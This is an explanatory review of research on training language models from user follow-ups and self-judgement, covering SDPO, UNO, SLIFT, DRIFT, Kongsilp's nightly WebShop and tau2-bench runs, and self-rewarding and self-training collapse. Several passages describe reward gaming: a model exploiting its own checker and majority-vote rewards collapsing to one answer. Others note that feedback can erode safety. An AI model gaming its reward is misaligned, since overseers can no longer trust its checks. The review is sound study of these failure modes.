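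The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's reply over a reference answer, correcting for length. IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify. The two ArenaHard tests also use a judge model, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard: maths and code | ArenaHard: creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
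|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the last model's improvement on it is about one prompt. The smallest model gained the most on AlpacaEval but became worse at maths and code.

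A control experiment suggests that the models did not simply learn to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which wrote the logged replies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The larger Qwen model also improved slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval when it trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, though its maths and code score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

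Another group later got less favourable results. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another selection from WildChat. The model's scores fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval, from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 62.3 to 60.5 on MMLU-Pro. A 14-billion-parameter model also got worse on all three. Li and colleagues were testing SDPO as a rival to their own method, and they trained an adapter (a small set of added parameters), so this wasn't an exact replication. Still, SDPO's gains depend on details of the data and training that neither group has isolated.

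### When the user is wrong, vague or has moved on

Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at follow-ups that change the subject. In one example, a user asks for an email about a project and then writes, "What is 27*4?" The signals for the email's words were close to zero, so this exchange would hardly change the model.

In some other cases, an unrelated message produced weakly positive signals, especially on tokens the model had been unsure about. The researchers suggest that the teacher often treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly positive evidence about the previous reply. That is reasonable if the user was satisfied, but a polite or impatient user may also move on after a bad answer. If the effect is common, it would slowly reinforce whatever the model said, much as hardening a label does. The examples are too few to show how common it is.

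A vague message such as "not quite" indicates that something in the reply disappointed the user, but the teacher has to infer which part. The objective has no term for how uncertain that inference is. If the model wrongly interprets "nothing too grand" as referring to the size of the restaurant, it may interpret the complaint the same way and penalise the wrong words.

The objective also does not check whether the user is right. Suppose that a model gives a museum's correct closing time with probability 0.90 and a particular wrong time otherwise. When a user says thanks, the teacher's probability for the correct time rises to 0.95. When a user mistakenly objects, it falls to 0.30. For a fixed set of teachers, the loss is smallest when the student's log odds equal the average of the teachers' log odds. If 95 users say thanks and five object, the student's probability for the correct time rises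 to 0.94.

But satisfied users often leave without replying. If only 15 of the 95 say thanks, the same five objections make up a quarter of the follow-ups, and the probability of the correct time falls to 0.88. The next round starts from 0.88, with a teacher that has learned from the same objections. Users who then receive the wrong time may rightly complain, which would push the probability back up if enough of them know the correct time.

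Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. They suggest guiding the teacher's interpretation of feedback by adding principles to its prompt, but they don't test this.

### How noisy are real follow-ups?

Li and colleagues used a language model to grade the first follow-up message in each of about 13,900 WildFB conversations. It rated 73% of the messages as relevant to the previous reply, but only 50% as fully usable, meaning that they were also specific, actionable and helpful for diagnosing a problem. For feedback from a simulated user, the fully usable share was 97%. Experiments with simulated users therefore test a method on much cleaner feedback than a deployed system would collect.

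Even usable feedback can be hard to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' follow-ups in WildChat and LMSYS, another collection of real conversations. They compared training that used only the polarity of the feedback (positive or negative) with training that also used its content, such as a request for clarification. Adding the content improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer, more complex and closer to what real users ask.

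### Rules that must pass a test

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, respond to noise by separating feedback that looks safe to learn from feedback that might be either valuable or wrong. Their method, UNO, works in five steps:

1. A language model discards empty feedback and turns the rest into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and to emphasise the real-world impact.
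2. The model rewrites the original reply to follow the rules, which gives a better and a worse version for training.
3. UNO groups similar requests and rules into clusters.
4. The model predicts the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. The average distance between its predictions and the users' rules is the cluster's "cognitive gap".
5. If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter on the cluster. The original model then compares the adapter's replies with its own on held-out requests, using the users' rules as a marking scheme, and UNO keeps the adapter only if it wins often enough.

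Clusters that have a large gap or fail the test go to a second kind of adapter, which learns to predict the user's criticism. The original model then uses the prediction to revise its draft. A request unlike anything in the log goes to the original model alone.

Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, where a simulated user comments on a model's replies and the trained model then answers new requests. UNO raised Qwen3-8B's average score across the four types of task from 64.3 to 66.9. Ordinary preference training on all the rewritten replies at once lowered it from 64.3 to 63.0.

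The argument for using the gap is that good feedback tends to agree with what the model would have expected, while noise is random. If half of all feedback is sound, and sound feedback is ten times as likely as noise to have a small gap, only one in 11 items in the small-gap group is noise. But a misconception that users share with the model is not random, and it would also have a small gap. The simulated test wouldn't catch it, because the test checks whether replies follow the rules, not whether the rules are correct. Users can teach the model most where the gap is large, so UNO is right to keep those cases.

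### Limiting an update to the scope of the feedback

Clear feedback may still apply to only one occasion. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone, and SDPO penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the first draft. They present this as teaching the model to write work emails more formally. But the user may have wanted only this email to be formal, in which case there was nothing wrong with the model's default.

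Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into separate points and gives each point one of three labels. A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking. Anything irrelevant, ambiguous or in conflict with the request is "Null", and the model doesn't learn from it. Only Fix points can change the model's default behaviour. On WildFB, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null.

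SLIFT then trains two adapters. The first learns the Fixes by a teacher-and-student method much like SDPO's, but the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and a penalty discourages drift from that model's usual answers. The second is given the current request and the finished reply, without any feedback, and either leaves the reply alone or recommends a refinement. It therefore has to learn from the Specs when a refinement is likely to be welcome.

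This method raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. Training Fixes and Specs together as default behaviour removed nearly all of the gain. Leaving out examples in which the second adapter should keep a reply unchanged did more harm, lowering the IFEval score to 72.2, far below the untrained model's 82.6.

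The labels are not fully reliable. A separate language model agreed with about 84% of the labels it checked on real feedback. The rubric also relies on the original model to judge what a valid answer must contain, so a user's false correction can be labeled a Fix if that model judges it plausible.

### Learning mainly from dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that users complain more than they praise. In the WildFeedback source data, about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, according to labels derived from GPT-4. DRIFT treats a reply that disappointed a user as the rejected answer and has the current model generate a new one, usually with the complaint as input. Preference training then makes the new answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each round repeats this with newly generated answers.

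After two rounds of training on about 11,000 dissatisfied replies, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% when corrected for length. Longer answers therefore probably explain much of the AlpacaEval gain.

No one checks whether the new answer is better. If a user wrongly rejected the correct closing time, DRIFT trains the model not to give that answer. The method works if the new answers are better often enough. A current model has an advantage here because older ChatGPT models wrote many of the rejected replies.

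This advantage may explain a good part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tried DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies from several models, scored by GPT-4, with no user complaints. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 55.1 to 59.3 on WildBench, slightly above its best score with real complaints, 58.4. Real dissatisfaction may still identify useful problems to work on, but the experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from contrasting new answers with weaker ones, regardless of why they are weaker.

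### Six rounds with real people

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler method, RESPECT, over a longer period. Crowdworkers played a game in which they described three to five abstract shapes out of ten, and an 8-billion-parameter model had to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns. After each round of about 330 games, a language model read what the player had said after each selection and judged whether it was positive or negative feedback. The researchers then retrained the game-playing model on all the selections so far that had received positive feedback. The share of successful games rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds.

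The method assumes that feedback is easier to understand than the task. Someone who doesn't know which shape looks like a bat can still tell that "not again" means a mistake. The developers used the original model, which had not been trained on the game, to interpret the feedback. They kept it frozen because they feared that training on so little data would damage its general knowledge of language.

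The score came from the game, which recorded whether the selected shapes were correct, and the judge never saw this information. Improvement on this score is much stronger evidence than a higher score from the judge, which supplied the labels. However, the players knew the correct answer and had to keep talking until the model found it, so they could hardly be mistaken about the goal and had less reason than ordinary users to change the subject.

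### Training during use

Most of the methods described so far collect a log and then train on it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent while people are using it. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a command or clicking a button. The system learns from whatever follows an action, such as a user's correction, a program's output or a change on the screen.

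The system extracts two kinds of signal. According to the summary in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model turns the evaluative signal into a numerical reward, and hindsight distillation similar to SDPO handles the signal that indicates what the agent should have done. A separate server does this work so that the agent can keep responding. Program output can be better evidence than a user's opinion, since an error message isn't affected by politeness or a change of mind. But the output shows only whether a command succeeded, and a command that runs without error may still be the wrong one.

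Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested continuous training, using simulated users with fixed style preferences. After 50 messages from a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 messages, the model soon reversed too. This is encouraging because it suggests that later messages can correct a wrong adaptation. However, the simulated users commented on every answer and were instructed to discuss only their preferences, and the judge was instructed to ignore factual accuracy. The test therefore excluded the mistaken, vague and distracted users who cause the difficulties.

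### How many rounds?

| Method | Who sent the follow-ups | What interpreted them | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | Crowdworkers | Original model, frozen | Six |
| SDPO on logs | ChatGPT users | The model in training | One, with two passes over the log |
| SDPO for personal style | Simulated users | The model in training | Continuous, up to 1,500 messages |
| UNO | Simulated users | Original model | Two |
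| SLIFT | Simulated users | Original model, frozen | Two |
| DRIFT | ChatGPT users | Fixed labels derived from GPT-4 | Two, or five with the 7B model |

(UNO and SLIFT each also ran a single round on real conversations.)

DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was 51.2 in the fifth, while the scores of two competing methods declined after the first. This is useful evidence about repeated training, but all five rounds used the same logged complaints, so users had no chance to object to any new fault the model developed, and misread objections could not make that fault worse.

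In the second round of the SLIFT experiment, the simulated user responded to the updated models. SLIFT's average MemoryBench score rose by 3.9 points in the first round and 1.8 in the second, while SDPO's rose by 0.9 and 0.5. Neither method showed signs of amplifying errors, but two rounds of unusually clear feedback would be unlikely to reveal it. Of the methods in the table, only RESPECT had real people respond to successive versions of the same model, and they were playing a game with a known answer.

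### Live products and safety evaluations

The detailed company accounts of training on live users, such as Amazon's for Alexa and Meta's for BlenderBot 3, are about older systems. The experiments with language models in this section used public logs, paid players and simulated users. Two projects had researchers at TikTok or Tencent, but their results also came from public datasets. The UNO paper acknowledges that such datasets lack the scale and diversity of a service with millions of sessions a day.

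Whether a product is exposed to the feedback loops described here depends on whether the company takes labels from users' reactions, whether the labeller changes, and how often a new version reaches users. A company's statement that it may train on conversations would not be enough to establish these details.

A safety evaluation tests one set of parameters, so it may not remain informative if the model keeps learning from users. Some of the users whose messages change the parameters want the model to behave badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that repeated interaction could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that people could exploit continual personalisation to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour. In their style experiment, 50 messages produced only about three parameter updates, yet the judge could usually tell the adapted model from the original. An evaluation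 of the original model would be a poor guide to the adapted model's style, and there is no general reason to expect safety-related behaviour to stay fixed when style changes.

One reply to the objection is that ordinary feedback may not make a model less safe. The DRIFT paper reports no increase in harmful behaviour over successive rounds when its models were tested on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and ToxiGen, which concerns toxic statements about social groups. This evidence comes from testing the updated models, as the objection requires, but it covers only that method and that log.

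A developer who updates one shared model can repeat the safety tests before each release and return to the previous version if a score falls, as Amazon did with its speech recogniser. The developer should compare each version with a fixed reference. If they compare it only with the previous version and allow the refusal rate for dangerous requests to fall by half a percentage point each time, ten updates could lower that rate by five points without failing a test.

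Personalisation makes this much harder, because each user may have a different model. A service with a million users and daily updates would create up to a million new versions a day. The developer could run a short automatic test on each version, or limit how far any version may differ from one that has passed a full evaluation. SLIFT's penalty for departing from the original model's answers partly provides such a limit, but it applies only to the logged text SLIFT trains on and gives no guarantee about requests that no user in the log has made.

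## Nightly self-training over weeks and months: a controlled comparison of judges

Most experiments that train language models on users' reactions stop after one or two rounds, before a judge's mistakes have had time to accumulate. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night for two weeks to a year and compared the results under different judges. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but its code and data are public.

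### A day's work and a night's training

The learner was Qwen3, an open language model, in versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Models of this size could run and train on a user's own phone or laptop. Training updated only a small adapter and left the original parameters fixed.

Most runs used a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. A shopper might ask for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model searches the shop and clicks through its pages until it buys something or reaches the 15-step limit. The benchmark scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request.

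Each run repeated the same cycle:

1. During the day, the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each result.
2. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to become lessons.
3. If the judge rejects an attempt, the model may try once more, with the user's comment as a hint. A retry that the judge accepts becomes a lesson, and the model also learns to prefer it to the first attempt.
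4. At night, the model trains on the new lessons and on recent old ones.
5. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 tasks that it never trains on, scored from 0 to 100.

Runs judged by the true outcome had no retries. In all, 127 runs made about 351,000 attempts.

On WebShop, nearly all the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model bought something on only 19% of exam tasks. Those purchases averaged 67 out of 100, which made the overall score about 13. After 14 days of training with the true outcome as judge, it bought something on 99% of tasks, and the purchases averaged 63. In a run that collapsed, the model had stopped buying. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about subtler skills, such as choosing a better product.

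### What each judge can see

| Judge | What it uses | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's score; it accepts 0.5 or more | No deployed system has it |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, read without error | It learns nothing from silent users |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | It can approve its own mistakes |
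| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's comment | It can misread or ignore the comment |
| Separate reader | The request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never the result | It can mistake politeness for approval |

The reader is a second 0.6-billion-parameter model with its own adapter. It stays frozen throughout a run, whereas a model that judges itself changes every night.

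### Self-judging rises for a week, then falls

In the first experiment, each judge had five runs of 14 days. The simulated user said nothing 20% of the time and otherwise gave a fixed kind of comment for each outcome.

| Judge | Average on day 7 | Average on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | – | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 45 | 23 |
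| No training | – | 14 |

One self-judged run crashed early, and the other nine all scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. The stated verdict accepted no failures (attempts that scored below 0.5), but it also accepted at most seven lessons per run. Three of its five runs still reached 54 to 61, and the other two hardly improved.

Kongsilp then let five new self-judged runs, with access to the user's words, continue for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6. By day 14 it had dropped to 15, no better than before training, and after a year it was 5, with three of the five runs at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 to day 365. This suggests that a year of nightly training does not by itself destroy the skill, although one run is weak evidence. Three alternative adapter designs, intended to protect earlier learning, did not prevent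 the decline.

In the self-judged runs, 17% to 47% of the lessons were failures, which is the most obvious explanation for the decline. However, all the runs except the true-outcome ones also used retries, followed by preference training. Kongsilp did not test a true-outcome judge with retries or a self-judge without them, so some of the gap may come from this difference.

### Polite reactions to failure

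The reader classifies each reaction as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear, and the model learns nothing from unclear reactions. Kongsilp built three successive versions of the reader. The first learned from satisfaction labels on real chats. For the second, a 32-billion-parameter model labelled a wider range of reactions, including some it had written to cover hard cases such as sarcasm.

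The second and third versions also used a more realistic simulated user. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up about half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. A language model worded the replies to suit a randomly chosen personality, such as blunt or very polite.

| Reader | Simulated user | Day-14 scores of the five runs | True-outcome average |
|---|---|---|---|
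| First version | Plain | One at 6, four at 34–59 | 62 |
| Second version | Realistic | Three at 0–3, two at 55 and 57 | 62 |
| Third version | Realistic | One at 0, four at 53–60 | 63 |

The three runs that collapsed under the second reader failed on the first night. In one of them, the model bought no loafers, and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this attempt its top score with 92% confidence, so it became a training example of not buying anything.

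One or two such lessons could do so much damage because the first night's training set was tiny, with zero to six lessons in each of the 20 runs that used a reader. Each step of a lesson also counted as a separate example, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps had about four times the weight of a typical purchase. Counting each lesson once and waiting for five lessons before training reduced the number of collapses, but two of five runs still ended at 0 to 3.

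A collapsed run also keeps producing the user reactions that mislead the reader. If the model buys nothing all day, about 15 of its 30 users give up. In a later test, the second reader misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes. At that rate, the run would add about two more examples of not buying to its training data each day and almost no good examples, which would lock in the error even though the judge never changes.

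### Asking first whether there is a verdict

The third reader first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, hedging, sarcasm and silence don't count. If the reaction is a clear verdict, the reader then decides whether it is positive or negative.

On 589 recorded give-ups and polite complaints, the third reader made six such mistakes, compared with 93 for the second. It also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain replies such as "ok, thanks", while the second accepted 70%. The test somewhat favours the third reader, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the give-up that had caused the trouble. Kongsilp also designed the simulated user.

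A larger reader probably would not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them to express something else. A confidence threshold gives only partial protection. The second reader's threshold kept false approvals below 3% on familiar kinds of task, but the rate rose to 8.1% for booking and ordering when Kongsilp left those tasks out of the reader's training.

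Even with the third reader, one run collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night, and it stayed at zero for all 60 days. Replaying old lessons, which is meant to prevent forgetting, kept training the model on its mistake.

### How much do wrong lessons explain?

Among the 97 WebShop runs that learned anything in their first 14 days, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Without the true-outcome runs, it was −0.61.

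Kongsilp acknowledges that this relationship is partly circular. A model that has stopped buying produces only failures for its judge to label, so low label precision can be a result of decline as well as its cause. Among the self-judged runs alone, the share of failures barely separated good runs from bad ones. That may be because the correlation counts all failures alike, although a lesson ending in the wrong purchase still teaches the model to finish, while one ending in no purchase teaches it not to.

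The first night gives better evidence, because every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining run, which never learned from anything, ended at 6. Because the users' reactions were partly random, chance largely determined which runs under a given reader learned from a failed attempt on the first night. This makes it much more plausible that learning from the failed attempt caused the collapse.

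### Clean but scarce lessons

The four surviving runs under the third reader were at 53 to 60 on day 14. By day 30 they had fallen to between 36 and 44, and by day 60 to between 9 and 22, about as low as the self-judged runs. The true-outcome runs averaged 62 on day 60.

These four runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome runs, because the reader accepted only 10% to 13% of their good attempts. Wrong lessons are not an obvious cause this time, since only 2% to 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures.

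Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the fade, because the first reader's runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains until day 14. However, the third reader's surviving runs were also doing well on day 14, and nobody followed the first reader's runs past that day. Repetition may be part of the reason. The nightly replay has room for about 40 to 50 WebShop lessons, so each lesson would stay for roughly two days at 20 new lessons a day, but for about three weeks at two a day. Training on so few examples that many times could narrow the model, much as 50 passes over the data harmed the speech synthesiser of Sanders and colleagues.

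At these rates, each run would also have trained on between two and 14 failures over 60 days, and a single failure had been enough to ruin a run on the first night. Kongsilp proposes a test that limits the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If those runs also get worse, a scarcity of lessons is enough to cause the decline.

### Sincere thanks for a failed task

Customers often don't know whether a purchase was right, though the WebShop user always did. Kongsilp tested this situation with τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), in which the model works as a customer-service agent and changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. Each run lasted 30 days, with three runs for each combination of judge and model size. The model practised only airline and retail tasks, but the exam also included telecom tasks.

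In one conversation, a customer wanted every upcoming flight cancelled. The agent failed to do this, but the customer ended with "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide." The third reader gave this the top score with 99% confidence because it correctly interpreted the customer, who was mistaken. Over the whole experiment, 80% of the attempts the reader accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for.

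| Judge and model size | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Correct lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome, 1.7 billion | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 100% |
| Reader, 1.7 billion | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 20% |
| True outcome, 0.6 billion | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 100% |
| Reader, 0.6 billion | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 20% |

An earlier test on untrained models suggests that thanks can be a misleading sign of success. They were a helpful signal in retail conversations, where the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. In airline conversations, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. A likely reason is that the correct action in some airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request, and customers seldom thank an agent for refusing. When a judge accepts failures more often than successes, selection alone can make the error rate grow.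 Only about 16 of the airline conversations had succeeded, so the airline percentages are rough.

The smaller model's results fit the pattern less well. It did not collapse, even though it took in 212 lessons in total, against the larger model's 232, and the same share of them was wrong. These figures count against Kongsilp's suggestion that it avoided collapse because it learned little, at about two conversations a day. Its success rate on retail tasks may have had less room to fall, since it was only 5% before any training.

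### Correct but lopsided lessons

Under the true-outcome judge, every τ²-bench lesson was correct, yet the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. When a judge accepts only successes, a model gets the most practice at what it already does well. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often, although there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise. Its airline score rose, while its scores in the other two domains fell.

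This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The retail score changed by only about two of 40 exam tasks. The telecom score fell further, and did so in all six true-outcome runs, but telecom received no lessons, so a better balance between airline and retail might not have prevented the fall. Kongsilp also did not run a τ²-bench control without training, which would have shown how much scores vary on their own.

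Other research gives the idea some support. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes five rounds of training on medical exam questions with two methods that teach a model from its own correct solutions. Under both, accuracy rose and then declined, possibly because the model overfitted to easy questions. Accuracy kept rising under another method that collected more of the difficult questions, though by less each round.

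Training can also narrow a model's behaviour before its accuracy falls. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model trained itself to absorb new information. In one configuration, the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 to 5 between the second and fourth rounds, while accuracy hardly changed. In another, accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 6.7% between the second and third rounds.

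### Self-rewarding models over a few rounds

The best-known case of a model judging itself had better results. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter model score its own answers out of five and then learn to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It also became a better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

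These gains came from only two rounds of self-judging, since the first of the three iterations used human data. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may have influenced the GPT-4 judge. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off and called their results preliminary. A later comparison, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), reports that the length-corrected win rate of a model trained this way fell from 26.7% to 24.0% over successive rounds.

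Training the judge explicitly may help. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements, and this brought those judgements closer to GPT-4's and to human rankings. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single round of training can easily fail if the initial model is poor, but that further rounds reduce the initial model's influence. Because the model rewards its own confident outputs, this training should help users only to the extent that those outputs are good.

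Kongsilp's models were about 40 to 120 times smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues trained, and size probably matters. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that self-improvement on logic puzzles raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% in relative terms. It estimates that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own judgements do more good than harm.

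### Longer runs on mathematics and code

A larger model can also decline. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, it initially improved as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model began giving nearly the same final answer to every question, which earned a perfect reward because the answers always agreed. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak, which a developer can find with a small set of labelled problems.

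He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it. Training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for the 600 steps tested, while training on 512 or more did not. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this effect of training-set size to a shared direction in the model's parameters, along which updates from many problems reinforce one another.

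Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm in one of these experiments. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems selected because the majority answer was almost always wrong, its scores on other mathematics tests still improved. By contrast, a few failed shopping attempts could stop Kongsilp's model from buying anything. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may still contain useful reasoning, but a shopping attempt that ends without a purchase doesn't show the model how to buy, which is what it most needs to learn.

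Correct labels do not guarantee stability either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a reward from an automatic code grader. In one long run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs at two model sizes repeatedly showed a smaller rise and fall. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the model to a few patterns that had earned rewards. The true-outcome run on WebShop lasted a year without collapsing. It used a gentler method that imitated successful attempts and replayed recent ones, but no experiment has tested whether this explains the difference.

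*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that in several self-improvement studies, gains stalled or reversed over many rounds, and that there is still no unified explanation. Some methods remain stable for longer. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable where three forms of self-reward collapsed.

He and colleagues also found steady improvement when the model's judgement was easy to get right. In a number game, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. A model that checked its own sums learned to exploit its checker around step 200, but then recovered and kept improving. Success still depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The base 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two wordings of the instructions, while a version trained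 to follow instructions improved with both.
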